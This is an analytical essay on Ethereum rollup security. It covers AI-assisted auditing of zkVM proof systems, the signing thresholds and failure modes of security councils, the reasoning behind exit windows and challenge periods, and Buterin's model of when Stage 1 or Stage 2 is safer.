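An AI auditor called zkao found the OpenVM flaw after scanning the code for more than nine and a half hours. Chaliasos and Pham had previously tried general-purpose models with simpler instructions. Those models labeled several findings critical or high, but none were exploitable. zkao also produced a long list of findings, from which people identified and confirmed the real bug. For the Miden audit, AI agents spent six months building analysis tools before the review began.

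Defenders found these bugs and had them fixed. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven others, in a cryptography library from Cloudflare, that defenders also found and had fixed. But most of this code is public, and attackers can run similar tools on it. They can also tell an AI to check whether a mistake in one zkVM appears in another. This makes one person more likely to find bugs in two systems, even if the systems share no code.

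A simple model suggests what matters. Suppose each of two proof systems has one soundness bug. An attacker finds each bug at a rate *a*, and defenders find and fix each at a rate *d*. The attacker gets to a particular bug first with probability *a* / (*a* + *d*). To exploit both together, the attacker must find one before the defenders fix either, and then find the other before the defenders fix either. The chance of that is:

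*a* / (*a* + *d*) × *a* / (*a* + 2*d*)

| Speed of bug-finding | Attacker can exploit one system | Attacker can exploit both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 17% |
| Attackers ten times faster | 91% | 76% |
| Defenders ten times faster | 9% | 0.4% |

If AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster, the chances stay the same and everything happens sooner. A second proof system helps greatly when defenders are ahead but only a little when attackers are. Defenders have some advantages, since they can scan code before releasing it and pay outsiders who report bugs, as Succinct did for the October flaw. An attacker who keeps a bug secret also risks someone else finding it and getting it fixed. One of the early SP1 flaws was found twice, once by three outside groups working together and once by Succinct while working on the next version.

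AI could also make proof systems more diverse. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, which removes a main objection to the method. A rollup might now afford a third or fourth client. But if the same model writes all of them, they may all fail on the same hard inputs. Using the same AI auditor for every version could have a similar effect. Using different models, languages and designs would be closer to what Littlewood and Miller recommend.

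The model also assumes that defenders can fix a bug as soon as they find it. They can't if nobody can change the contracts, and where Stage 2's 30-day wait applies, an attacker can use that time to look for the second bug. Undiscovered bugs are still a concern. In EconoTimes' *Aztec CEO Says Tierra Has Not Undergone Full Protocol Verification* (2026), Zac Williamson says that AI-assisted reviews found critical flaws in the cryptographic libraries of Aztec's V5 release, and that advanced AI could find flaws in its new version, Tierra.

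## What may a security council do, and what limits it?

A council that can repair a broken proof system can also steal the deposits, so most rollups give it separate powers and require more signatures for the dangerous ones.

### Which powers need the most signatures

A council's strongest power is to upgrade the contracts instantly, because a council that can replace the contracts can give itself any other power. On Arbitrum One, the council has no regular right to cancel payments from the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the rollup. But L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* notes that the council could overwrite those payments by upgrading the contracts behind them.

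| Power | Usual threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Override the proof system's result | 75% or more | At least 6 of 8 at Stage 1 |
| Upgrade the contracts at once | 75% or more | 9 of 12 on Arbitrum One and Starknet, 7 of 9 on Taiko |
| Veto an upgrade during its delay | 75% or more | 9 of 12 on Arbitrum One |
| Pause the rollup | Low, or a single outside body | 3 of 12 on Scroll while it had a council, the Optimism Foundation on OP Mainnet |
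| End a pause | Varies | 10 of 13 on OP Mainnet, a minority of the council on Scroll |
| Post proven state roots if the operator won't | Low | 3 of 12 on Starknet |
| Challenge a false root | Very low | 1 of 8 on Kinto |

A low threshold is safe for the last two powers because the proof system still decides the result. Three dishonest members of Starknet's council would need a valid proof to post a root, and a dishonest challenger on Kinto could only start a dispute. A low threshold also protects against members being bribed not to act, since ten of Starknet's twelve members would have to refuse.

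A veto needs a high threshold for a different reason. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) points out that four of Arbitrum's twelve members can block a veto by not taking part, which lets an upgrade approved by the DAO go ahead. Nobody can tell whether an absent member objected to the veto or was just busy, so the company behind the rollup would struggle to force a veto through. On OP Mainnet, the same uncertainty previously made it easier to bribe members to allow a theft. It could also make bribery easier on Arbitrum if an attacker gained control of the DAO's vote, though users would have time to leave before the upgrade took effect.

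Five of the nine members of Taiko's security council can approve an ordinary upgrade, which then waits while token holders decide whether to veto it. An emergency upgrade needs seven members and has no delay. Its contents stay encrypted until it takes effect, so an attacker can't learn about a bug by reading the fix.

### Counting organizations instead of keys

Under the Stage 1 rules, all the keys of one organization count as a single member, so L2BEAT calculates the fewest organizations that could provide the required signatures.

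Suppose one company holds two keys in a 9-of-12 council and ten other organizations hold one each. The company and seven others can produce nine signatures, so the effective threshold is 8 of 11 organizations, or 73%, which is below the required 75%. If the company held four keys, the threshold would be 6 of 9, or 67%.

According to L2BEAT, Starknet's rules allow up to three council members from one organization. Blocking a decision takes four members, so no organization can do it alone, but a council with three members from one organization would fail L2BEAT's test. Starknet's *Security Council* lists twelve different organizations, including StarkWare, which develops the rollup, so the present council would not fail.

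Councils differ in how much they reveal about their members. The Arbitrum Foundation publishes each member's name and blockchain address, so anyone can see who signed what. Base does the same but withholds the names of the people who sign for member companies, citing their privacy and security. Scroll kept the list matching members to addresses in internal documents, so outsiders could count the signatures on an upgrade but couldn't check whose they were.

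### How many votes does the proof system have?

Buterin describes the stages in terms of the council's "share of the vote". The calculation treats the proof system as an extra member that always votes for its own result. This member has just enough votes for a simple majority of the enlarged body to produce the same decisions as the council's actual rule.

For a 6-of-8 council, the proof system needs three of the eleven total votes, or about 27%. Six members can then override it by six votes to five, but if only five try, the proof system and the other three members win by six votes to five.

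If *k* of *n* council members can override the proof system, the proof system effectively has 2*k* − *n* − 1 votes. For a 9-of-12 council, that is five votes out of 17, or 29%. Four members can block an override, because their votes and the proof system's five add up to nine, a majority of the 17.

| Rule | Members needed to block | Proof system's votes | Proof system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0 of 7 | 0% |
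| 7 of 12 | 6 | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| 5 of 8 | 4 | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| 9 of 12 | 4 | 5 of 17 | 29% |
| 10 of 13 | 4 | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 7 of 15 | 47% |

Under a simple majority rule, the proof system has one vote or none, so its role is little more than advisory. L2BEAT says a 75% threshold gives the proof system at least "half" of the power, which seems inconsistent with its 27% share of the votes. L2BEAT may be measuring power on a scale from 0% to 50%, because a proof system with more than 50% of the votes could never lose. On that scale, 27% is slightly more than halfway.

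The calculation overstates the proof system's power because it treats each decision as separate. A council that wins once can use an instant upgrade to remove the proof system permanently.

### The councils of Arbitrum, Optimism and Base

| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 | 13 | 11, plus Coinbase |
| Approval for an instant upgrade | 9 of 12 | 10 of 13 and the Optimism Foundation | 9 of 12, counting Coinbase |
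| How members are chosen | DAO election | Election by token holders' delegates | Selection criteria, with no election described |
| Terms | One year, in two groups | One year, in two groups | Two groups, with terms ending in October 2026 and January 2027 |

Anyone can stand for Arbitrum's council, subject to screening by the Arbitrum Foundation. L2BEAT reports that members often debate proposals at length and that the rollup's operator can't count on any of them to sign automatically. L2BEAT has reviewed upgrades for Scroll's council, and Optimism lists it as a delegate. This involvement gives it unusually good information, but also a reason to think well of councils.

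Arbitrum changed the structure of its council partly to keep its L2BEAT grade. The Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) cited L2BEAT's stricter requirements and received 188.6 million votes in favor and about 77,000 against. The total was only about 7% above the required quorum, so turnout was a bigger obstacle than opposition. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025) reviewed later changes that lengthened terms and adjusted thresholds to make elections more practical, though L2BEAT still listed one-year terms in 2026.

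On OP Mainnet, a candidate for the security council needs approval from at least eight of the top 100 delegates before the vote. The contracts don't enforce the result, however. The sitting council has to sign the change of members, so members who lost could in principle refuse to sign. No code makes the council follow the token holders' decisions on ordinary upgrades either.

Optimism's council can't upgrade the contracts without the foundation's approval. That protects users from a dishonest council, but it gives the foundation a veto over repairs. The council can act alone to pause the rollup or switch off open fraud proofs.

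CryptoSlate's *Base becomes 10th L2 network to reach at least Stage 1 decentralization* reported that Base's upgrades originally needed 75% approval from a group made up of Base, Optimism and ten independent entities. By February 2026, the group was Coinbase and eleven others. L2BEAT's entry for Base describes Coinbase and the council as acting together. If that means Coinbase must always sign, the 9-of-12 rule requires signatures from Coinbase and eight of the other eleven, so Coinbase can block any upgrade by itself.

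Base chooses council members partly for "strong alignment" with its mission and values. Four of the eleven run applications built on Base: the exchange Aerodrome, the lender Moonwell, the restaurant platform Blackbird and the photo app Moshicam. Two others are a former Coinbase lawyer and a former core contributor to Base. These members would probably refuse to sign a theft because it would ruin their own businesses or reputations. They may be less willing to oppose Coinbase over an upgrade that is merely bad for users. Arbitrum's elections protect better against this reluctance, as long as enough token holders vote.

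### Could users leave if the council disappeared?

L2BEAT's 2025 rules stopped rollups from depending on a council supermajority to protect withdrawals. Some teams complied by giving a small group of council members a routine job that code could have done. In the second half of 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed to end this practice with a "walkaway test", which would require the Stage 1 rule on withdrawals to hold even if the council were permanently inactive. L2BEAT had noticed some projects losing interest in improving their proof systems or in letting users force transactions through.

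Starknet relies on its council the most. Only two parties can post state roots there, the usual operator and a group of council members with a 3-of-12 threshold. If the operator censors Alice's withdrawal, she can ask the council members to post a root that includes it. L2BEAT sees several problems with this:

- The members may not be able to run a prover in time, since that takes a lot of equipment and coordination.
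- The operator could post another root first, leaving the members with a proof that starts from an outdated one.
- Nobody has specified how Alice should contact the members, and L2BEAT found in October 2026 that they still had no deadline for responding.

On Kinto, which has since lost its Stage 1 grade, any one of eight council members could challenge a false root, so a theft would have required all eight to fail to challenge the root. L2BEAT would have preferred to let anyone challenge, but Kinto had no easy way to allow that. Its version of Arbitrum's software was vulnerable to long delays if outsiders could open disputes. The newer version, BoLD, requires large bonds, such as the 3,600 ether that a party proposing a root on Arbitrum One must put up, and its developer discourages small chains from using it.

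Scroll let a small multisig pause the rollup indefinitely, and a minority of the council could end the pause. L2BEAT suggested a pause that expires automatically, as on OP Mainnet, so that users wouldn't need the council's help.

A reply on Starknet's forum, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, argues that the ability to survive without a council should be a Stage 2 requirement, because otherwise Stages 1 and 2 would differ only in how a rollup handles upgrades. The counterproposal would leave Stage 1 unchanged and define a new Stage 2 that requires both forced transactions with a maximum delay and several independent parties ordering transactions. The current Stage 2 requirements would become Stage 3.

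The counterproposal also says that forced transactions are too slow for much of finance. A loan can be liquidated within seconds, so a borrower can't wait a day to add collateral. That is a good argument for sharing control over the order of transactions, but Starknet hasn't achieved this either, because StarkWare controls all five of its sequencers.

L2BEAT's own history gives the counterproposal some support. In January 2025, it considered the same requirement, left it out after discussions with projects, and called it a critical step towards Stage 2. But Starknet's arrangement still gives Alice little assurance that she can withdraw, because she would depend on three people who may never have run a prover and don't have to answer by a particular date.

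L2BEAT doesn't appear to have adopted the requirement. *Methodology & Framework*, an index of L2BEAT's forum, shows one reply to the proposal and no activity after December 2025. In October 2026, L2BEAT still rated Starknet Stage 1, but its project pages listed Starknet as failing the walkaway test and Arbitrum One as passing it. Listing the failure tells users about the problem, but it puts less pressure on Starknet than a downgrade would.

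A rollup that passes the test may still need a council, because the Stage 1 rule makes an exception for bugs. L2BEAT's proposal named Base as already meeting the requirement, but if a soundness alert now switched off Base's ZK verifier, users would still need Coinbase and the council to repair it.

### How councils fail

Attackers often use malware and deception against people who hold multisig keys. According to L2BEAT, no such attack on a security council had succeeded by July 2026. This is encouraging, but there have been few councils, and none has existed for very long.

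An attacker may not need to steal keys if council members sign an upgrade without checking what it does. Nearly all of Arbitrum's members have their own tools to check upgrades. Scroll's team supplied tools and step-by-step guides, in which members often found mistakes, and L2BEAT once found a wrongly assigned permission that had to be fixed. Taiko's members have no such tools, and its encrypted emergency upgrades are hard to check on the small devices that many signers use.

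L2BEAT believes that in most councils at least one person checks each proposal in some depth. In a 9-of-12 council, that person would still have to persuade three other members to block it.

**Collusion.** Outsiders can count a multisig's keys, but they can't easily tell whether different people hold them. Kiepuszewski gives the example of Multichain, a bridge between blockchains that claimed to be very decentralized but wasn't. It suffered a huge loss, and he says it is still unclear whether outsiders or insiders were responsible. This kind of deception is harder when members are publicly known and come from separate organizations.

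A company that can abolish its security council can escape the council's control without corrupting its members. Scroll's team decided on its own to remove its council. L2BEAT thinks token holders should have voted on the removal. It would also have preferred a delay of at least 30 days instead of the usual seven, since the change let the team upgrade the contracts alone.

**Legal orders.** A UK court had the team behind the Oasis protocol use its multisig to extract funds. Kiepuszewski argues that this would have been impossible with members in many countries, because no court order can reach all of them. But a court only needs to reach enough members to approve or block an upgrade. Five of the eleven signers on Base's February 2026 list were in the United States, as is Coinbase, so American courts could have reached six of the twelve parties. That is too few to approve an upgrade but more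 than enough to block one. Starknet's rule that fewer than half of its members may come from one country can still leave that country's courts able to block an upgrade.

Scroll's council was supposed to protect users from abuse, but the team could change some fee settings without it. Over six days, the team raised two settings that determine what users pay for posting data to Ethereum, and users paid far too much. The council had no monitoring for such changes. L2BEAT recommends either giving a council control of these settings and the tools to monitor them, or clearly excluding the settings from its duties.

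Security councils can be slow to act. Starknet says its council lets the network respond to an attack "within minutes". Arbitrum's council, whose members check upgrades carefully, takes at least 24 hours on average and usually longer. Asking members to hurry is risky, because an attacker could stage an emergency to get them to approve a malicious upgrade.

L2BEAT's solution is to leave the first response to the rollup's operator, who can immediately pause the system or refuse an attacker's transactions. This gives the council more time to make the repair. On OP Mainnet, the foundation can similarly pause the rollup for up to six months. It needs the council's approval to pause again, and the council can end the pause early and revoke the foundation's power to pause.

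### Letting one member delay withdrawals

The main objection Buterin hears to launching at Stage 1 is that six of eight council members may not sign a repair fast enough. He suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks to give the others time to act.

Suppose each of eight members has a 50% chance of being reachable within an hour, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least six is about 14%, but the chance of reaching at least one is 99.6%. If any one member can trigger a delay, an attacker would have to bribe or disable all eight to prevent it, and a member who abused this power couldn't use it to take money.

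That member could still cause a lot of trouble. If each of the eight members used one two-week delay in turn, users would wait 16 weeks. Buterin doesn't say how often a member could use the power, so a rollup would need to set a limit. It could require the council's approval for a second delay, as OP Mainnet does for the foundation's pauses.

The delay also works only if a member notices the problem before the money leaves, so it can't help with roots that become final immediately.

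## How long must upgrades and withdrawals wait?

Rollups use two delays, which are easy to confuse because both had a seven-day minimum at Stage 1 until April 2026. An exit window gives users time to withdraw after an upgrade is announced and before it takes effect, which protects them from people who want to change the code. A challenge period protects users from a false root under the existing code. A long exit window does little harm until someone finds an urgent bug, but a long challenge period slows down every withdrawal.

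### How much of an exit window can users use?

The time users have to decide whether to leave before an upgrade is the notice period minus the time a withdrawal takes. If both are seven days, a user who doesn't start withdrawing as soon as the rollup announces the upgrade will still have money in the bridge when the upgrade takes effect.

An ordinary upgrade on Arbitrum One waits 8 days on the rollup, 6 days and 8 hours for the challenge period on its way to Ethereum, and then 3 days on Ethereum, for a total of 17 days and 8 hours. L2BEAT counts 10 of those days as the exit window. The table shows why, assuming the sequencer refuses to process Alice's withdrawal and leaving out the hour or so until the next state root.

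| Time since the upgrade entered the queue | If Alice can force a transaction | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | She sends her withdrawal to a contract on Ethereum | The sequencer ignores her withdrawal |
| 11 days | The withdrawal enters the rollup and its challenge period begins | The sequencer still ignores it |
| 17 days 8 hours | She collects her money as the upgrade takes effect | The upgrade takes effect with her money inside |

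In the right-hand column, a longer exit window wouldn't help, because the operator could ignore her for 30 days as easily as for ten. L2BEAT rated the exit window of one rollup with validity proofs as "None" because its operator could censor withdrawals.

A forced transaction gets around the sequencer. Alice sends her withdrawal to an inbox contract on Ethereum, and the sequencer has a limited time to include it. Arbitrum Research's *Protecting L3 chains from L2 censorship* explains that the limit on Arbitrum is 24 hours, after which anyone can insert the transaction into the rollup's sequence by calling the contracts on Ethereum. On Base the delay is at most 12 hours. From then on, a state root that leaves the transaction out is false, and the proof system should reject it.

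Forced transactions also depend on the exit window. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy for institutions, points out that an escape route guarantees nothing if the operator can remove it with an upgrade. It cites the December 2025 study of 129 projects, which found that 86% allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. IPTF also warns that if everyone leaves at once, Ethereum's fees will spike, so some users may not be able to afford to leave during the window.

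A Stage 1 grade doesn't guarantee notice either. The seven-day rule applies only to upgrades from outside the security council, and L2BEAT lists Base's exit window as "None". In June 2026, an update to Base's verifier took effect 43 minutes after Coinbase added its approval to the council's. Base publishes upgrades before the signing, but no contract enforces a minimum notice period.

### Where seven days came from

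Challengers would need a challenge period even if a single transaction could settle every dispute, because someone could keep that transaction off Ethereum. According to L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, the biggest misconception about the period is that it lasts a week because a dispute takes that long.

*Reducing challenge times in rollups* (Felten, 2023) distinguishes two ways an attacker can censor a transaction, weak and strong censorship. In weak censorship, also called soft censorship, the people who assemble blocks leave the transaction out. This fails as soon as one of them includes it. In strong censorship, a majority of Ethereum's validators discards any block that contains the transaction, and can do so indefinitely.

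A hostile majority of block producers can't take ether from an ordinary Ethereum account, because it can't forge the owner's signature. On an optimistic rollup, however, a false root becomes final if nobody challenges it in time, so a majority that blocks the challenge can steal the deposits. *Nearly-zero cost attack scenario on Optimistic Rollup*, written when miners still produced Ethereum's blocks, describes how an attacker might recruit such a majority by promising every miner who joins a share of the stolen deposits. Once most have joined, the rest lose their income, because the majority discards their blocks. Participants in the discussion concluded that the community would need much more than a day to agree on a response. One developer had used a two-week wait in a prototype and had even suggested waiting months.

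The response would be to fork Ethereum, switching to a version of the chain that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the censorship, five days to organize and activate the fork, and one day for honest challengers to complete the dispute. There is little evidence for the five-day estimate. Buterin's benchmark is Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, which took six days in 2016. Another fork that year, after the theft from an investment fund called The DAO, took nearly a month. He also thinks a minority of validators could exclude the censors more quickly, without a full software upgrade, though he expects an attack on this scale to cause a lot of confusion.

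An attacker could also make the censorship harder to notice. If honest challengers have to make 35 moves, the attacker can delay each one by about five hours. The delays add up to about 175 hours, slightly more than a week, without any transaction being blocked for a whole day.

### The case for five days

In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period at Stage 1 to five days. L2BEAT no longer requires Stage 1 rollups to survive strong censorship, because their users already accept the more likely danger of a council that can replace the contracts immediately. The five days include one day for an attacker who bribes block producers and four days for problems on Ethereum's network.

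The day for bribery comes from a model by Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. A defender with a budget *D* must get *N* transactions into Ethereum within *T* blocks. In each block the defender offers a tip, and an attacker with a budget *A* can see it and pay the block's producer at least as much to leave the transaction out. The attacker can force a win exactly when:

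(*T* − *N* + 1) / *N* × *D* ≤ *A*

The defender's best plan is to offer *D*/*N* every time. The attacker can let *N* − 1 transactions through without losing, but must match that offer in each of the other *T* − *N* + 1 blocks.

Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day. If the defender needs only one transaction, an attacker with $100 billion can spend an average of about $14 million per block over a day, so a transaction with a slightly higher tip gets through within the day. L2BEAT considers this acceptable. The defender wouldn't get the tip back, though, whereas the winner of a dispute recovers its bond.

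The result depends heavily on how many transactions the defender needs. Berger and colleagues estimate that a defender on Arbitrum may need about 60. The table applies their formula to an attacker with $10 billion.

| Time available | Defender's budget for one transaction | Defender's budget for 60 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $33 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1 day | $1.4 million | $84 million |
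| 5 days | $0.28 million | $17 million |
| 7 days | $0.2 million | $12 million |

In *Cont*, L2BEAT's earlier discussion of the change, the defender needed only one transaction because L2BEAT assumed that this transaction would extend the challenge period back to seven days. The April announcement doesn't require such an extension. One transaction is a fair assumption for Base, where a single ZK proof can contest a root, but it is too optimistic for Arbitrum. If network trouble used up four of the five days, an Arbitrum defender could need $84 million for tips instead of $1.4 million.

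The model is pessimistic in other ways. About 2% of Ethereum's block producers use default software that takes the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a challenge out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the block with better-paying transactions, which costs about 60 times the defender's tip. Berger and colleagues calculate that these blocks cut the defender's budget for a week-long dispute from $12 million to $5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum, a committee could also require a block to include certain transactions. A 20-member committee could bring the budget below $1 million, but L2BEAT cautions that the benefit shrinks if validators are willing to produce no block.

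The four days allowed for network trouble are a safety margin chosen without a model. Ethereum's worst failure of this kind split the chain in 2016, and almost everyone was back on the correct chain within 12 hours. L2BEAT multiplied that by eight to allow for worse attacks, such as cutting a challenger off from the network or exploiting bugs in Ethereum's software. One reader of the earlier discussion objected that attackers could combine these methods with bribery. Adding the two periods covers an attacker who uses network attacks and bribery one after the other, provided the network trouble ends within four days.

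Stage 2 still requires a minimum of seven days, because it aims to make deposits as safe as ether held on Ethereum itself, even against a hostile majority of validators.

Arbitrum One had fallen below the old minimum by accident. Its wait was set to last about a week with an Ethereum block every 13 seconds, but blocks now come every 12 seconds, so it lasts 6 days and 8 hours. L2BEAT left the rollup at Stage 1 while discussing the new rule.

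### Would one day be enough?

Buterin goes further in *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*, arguing that one or two days are enough at Stage 1. If the only challenger has just gone to bed when somebody posts a false root, and Ethereum fails for 12 hours as soon as the challenger wakes up, about 20 hours are lost, so there is still time to respond. A day would be too short for a newcomer to check the software and risk a deposit of 3,600 ether, which is another reason he wants any one council member to be able to extend the wait.

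One commenter worried that a shorter wait would add billions of dollars to the reward for a majority attack. Buterin replied that the attackers would risk losing millions of ether, which he thought was worth more than the rollups' deposits. Another commenter doubted that people would fork Ethereum to save a rollup with $20 million in it, and pointed out that attackers could also profit by betting against ether. The doubt about forking also weakens the case for a seven-day wait, which won't stop a hostile majority if nobody is willing to fork.

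A better objection is that rollups would have less incentive to move to Stage 2 if withdrawals took one day at Stage 1 and seven at Stage 2, because their users would be worse off. Buterin expects Stage 2 rollups to avoid this by combining fast proof systems, so that only a failure triggers the seven-day wait. A reply in the same thread pointed out that optimistic rollups don't currently pay for ZK proofs and might not want to start. Most of Base's roots still have no ZK proof because of the cost, which supports this point.

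Other commenters proposed compromises, one of which would let users withdraw up to 1% of a rollup's total value after a day and make the rest wait a week. That would limit the damage from a quick theft while keeping ordinary withdrawals fast.

Rollups could also extend the wait only when there are signs of censorship. When validators discard a block, they leave an empty slot that a contract on Ethereum can count. Felten assumes that at least 10% of validators are honest, so honest validators should produce about 69 of every 688 blocks. The 688 slots take 2 hours and 18 minutes. If no more than 34 blocks are missing by then, the chance that attackers removed every honest block is less than one in a million, and the rollup could accept a root early. According to L2BEAT, this idea was dropped in 2024 because of a possible attack.

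SilentCicero suggests that the people who check the rollup should report to Ethereum every 64 blocks. If any of them misses a report, the wait grows, up to seven days. An attacker who censors a report therefore only gives the defenders more time. But one checker with a broken computer can also lengthen the wait for everyone. Even hourly reports would cost each checker about $26,000 a year at $3 per transaction.

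### What shorter waits do for users

Base's Beryl upgrade cut the wait for roots with one proof from seven days to five on 25 June 2026. Roots with both proofs still take one day. Base says the change frees liquidity providers' money sooner, which should lower their fees.

Most users pay a provider to avoid the wait, so they will probably notice the change mainly in the fee. Hayden Adams, the founder of the exchange Uniswap, gave the example of a provider with $10 million to lend. If withdrawals take seven days, it can cover $10 million of them a week. By the same arithmetic, it can cover $14 million a week if they take five days and $70 million if they take one.

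Providers disagree about how much a shorter wait would reduce fees. Hart, who works on the bridging service Across, said that when a lot of money leaves a rollup at once, providers may charge 2% or more to lock up their funds for a week. He thought a one-day wait would cap the fee at about 0.25%, and a one-hour wait at about 0.02%. Greg, the developer who pointed out that providers can rebalance through an exchange, expected fees to fall by only 20–30% if the wait went from seven days to one. Either way, going from seven days to five is a small change.

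### When a repair has to wait

An exit window gives users time to leave before a bad upgrade takes effect, but it delays urgent fixes just as long. Suppose the developers of a Stage 2 rollup find a flaw in its proof system and publish a fix, which must wait 30 days. An attacker reads the fix, works out the flaw and proposes a false root the next day. After a seven-day challenge period, the attacker takes the deposits, about three weeks before the fix takes effect. Users can try to withdraw first, but only those who start almost immediately will get out in time.

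Buterin accepted this risk in the 2022 discussion of *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*. His solution was to let people intervene when proof systems disagree. L2BEAT's exception to the 30-day rule follows the same idea, and lets the council upgrade the rollup at once if a contract on Ethereum detects a bug.

The exception lets the council make some urgent repairs without giving it a general right to skip the wait. But a dishonest council that knows of a soundness bug could submit two contradictory proofs itself, and users would then lose their 30 days' notice.

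Many serious bugs also produce no contradiction. In May 2026, someone discovered that anyone could send a message from Arbitrum One that would make its bridge lose the right to deliver upgrades approved by the Arbitrum DAO. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that no funds were at risk and that the council could have restored the right afterwards. The foundation told the council at 00:24 on 22 May, and its fix took effect at 18:50 on 24 May, about 66 hours later. The fix blocked only that message and left the full repair to a later upgrade.

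The challenge period gave the council enough time, since a harmful message would have had to wait about six days before doing damage. If the wait had been the one or two days that Buterin favors, an attacker who acted when the council got the news could have finished before the fix was ready, unless a member had extended the wait.

A Stage 2 council couldn't have helped, because the flaw involved no conflicting proofs for a contract to detect. The DAO could have approved a fix itself, but its upgrades wait eight days on the rollup before they are sent to Ethereum. An attacker's message would have arrived first and blocked the route the fix needed.

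## When is removing the override safer than keeping it?

Arbitrum's council could repair the May 2026 flaw because it can still replace the contracts immediately. Nine dishonest members could use the same power to steal the deposits. Whether a rollup is safer without this override depends on how likely the council and the code each are to fail. Buterin's *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* offers a simple way to compare these risks.

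He assumes that each council member independently has a 10% chance of "breaking". A broken member signs wrong results and refuses to sign right ones. At Stage 0, 4 of 7 council members can overrule the proof system. At Stage 1, it takes 6 of 8. The rollup has only one proof system, so at Stage 2 the council never has a disagreement to settle and plays no part. Let *p* be the chance that the proof system breaks.

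- At Stage 0, the rollup fails if at least four of the seven members break. There are 35 ways to pick four members, so exactly four break with a chance of 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or 0.2552%. Adding the cases of five, six and seven gives 0.2728%, whatever *p* is.
- At Stage 1, the rollup can fail in two ways. If the proof system breaks, six working members must correct it, so three broken ones are enough to prevent that. The chance of three or more is 3.81%. Six or more broken members can also force a false result through a working proof system, which has a chance of 0.0023%. The total is 0.0381*p* + 0.0023%.
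- At Stage 2, the rollup fails whenever the proof system does, so the risk is *p*.

Buterin plots these risks on a chart. Calculating where the lines cross shows that Stage 0 is safest if *p* is above about 7.1%, Stage 2 if *p* is below about 0.0024% (one in 41,000), and Stage 1 in between.

| Chance that the proof system breaks | Risk at Stage 0 | Risk at Stage 1 | Risk at Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
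| 20% | 0.27% | 0.76% | 20% |
| 7.1% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

If the proof system has a 1% chance of being broken, moving from Stage 1 to Stage 2 makes the rollup about 25 times as likely to fail. The worst combination is a Stage 2 rollup with a proof system of Stage 0 quality.

From this, Buterin advises teams to launch at Stage 1 or higher, because Stage 0 is "pretty much never justified", and not to hurry to Stage 2, especially if that takes effort away from making the proof system sound. The second piece of advice follows from the numbers. The first needs more support, since a 7.1% chance of failure doesn't seem absurd for a brand-new proof system. To support it, Buterin points out that the model is too simple in two ways: council members can fail together, because someone coerces or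 hacks them all in the same way, and a rollup can combine several proof systems, which lowers *p*. He thinks both make Stages 1 and 2 more attractive than they appear in the chart.

### What if council members fail together?

Buterin doesn't put numbers on these corrections. The calculations below extend his model and are not his own.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as malware in shared signing software, breaks every council member at once, and that members otherwise still fail independently. If every member fails, Stage 0 and Stage 1 rollups both fail, so the choice between them still depends on the other 99% of cases and the crossover stays at 7.1%. The crossover between Stages 1 and 2 rises from 0.0024% to about 1.04%. A team deciding whether to give up its council is then, in effect, comparing the chance that an attacker defeats the proof system with the chance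 that an attacker defeats the whole council.

That result supports Buterin's claim about Stage 2 but not his claim about Stage 1. For Stage 1 to be safer than Stage 0, some council members must be unaffected by the common cause of failure.

Suppose instead that the 1% event breaks only the people who work for the company behind the rollup. At Stage 0, the company may hold four of the seven keys, and those four can do anything. At Stage 1, it may hold at most five of the eight, so it needs help from one of three outsiders. If each outsider still has a 10% chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The event adds about one percentage point to the risk at Stage 0 but, if the proof system works, only about 0.27 points at Stage 1. Stage 1 is now safer than Stage 0 unless *p* is above about 22%.

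| Assumption | Stage 0 is safest above | Stage 2 is safest below |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's model | 7.1% | 0.0024% |
| Each member breaks 5% of the time | 3.3% | 0.00004% |
| Each member breaks 20% of the time | 15.8% | 0.15% |
| 1% chance that everyone breaks together | 7.1% | 1.04% |
| 1% chance that the company's members break together | 22% | 0.29% |

The second and third rows show that the figure of 0.0024% is not very reliable. It comes almost entirely from the chance that six people break independently, so doubling each person's chance of breaking makes this about fifty times as likely.

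The model also counts a member who has lost a key as one who would sign a theft. Kiepuszewski's remark about bribes, that people would sooner take a long flight than sign something malicious, suggests that absence is much more common. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of failing to sign a repair, but only a 1% chance of signing a theft. If members fail independently, six of them are so unlikely to sign a theft that Stage 2 is practically never the safest choice. Stage 0 also prevents theft better than Stage 1 unless *p* is below about 0.001%, because it is easier to gather four honest people for a repair than six.

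Adding the 1% chance that the company's members all turn bad reverses this, making Stage 1 safer than Stage 0 again for any *p* up to about 22%. The argument against Stage 0 therefore depends on the risk from insiders and on the outsiders' independence. Outsiders whom the company picks for their loyalty would provide less protection than the calculation assumes.

### How likely is a proof system to fail?

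The model is useful in practice only if someone can estimate *p*. L2BEAT reproduces Buterin's chart but calls the probabilities subjective and tells users to decide for themselves whether a project is mature enough for its stage. The model also doesn't specify what period the probabilities cover. A year is a natural choice, as long as the members' 10% covers a year too.

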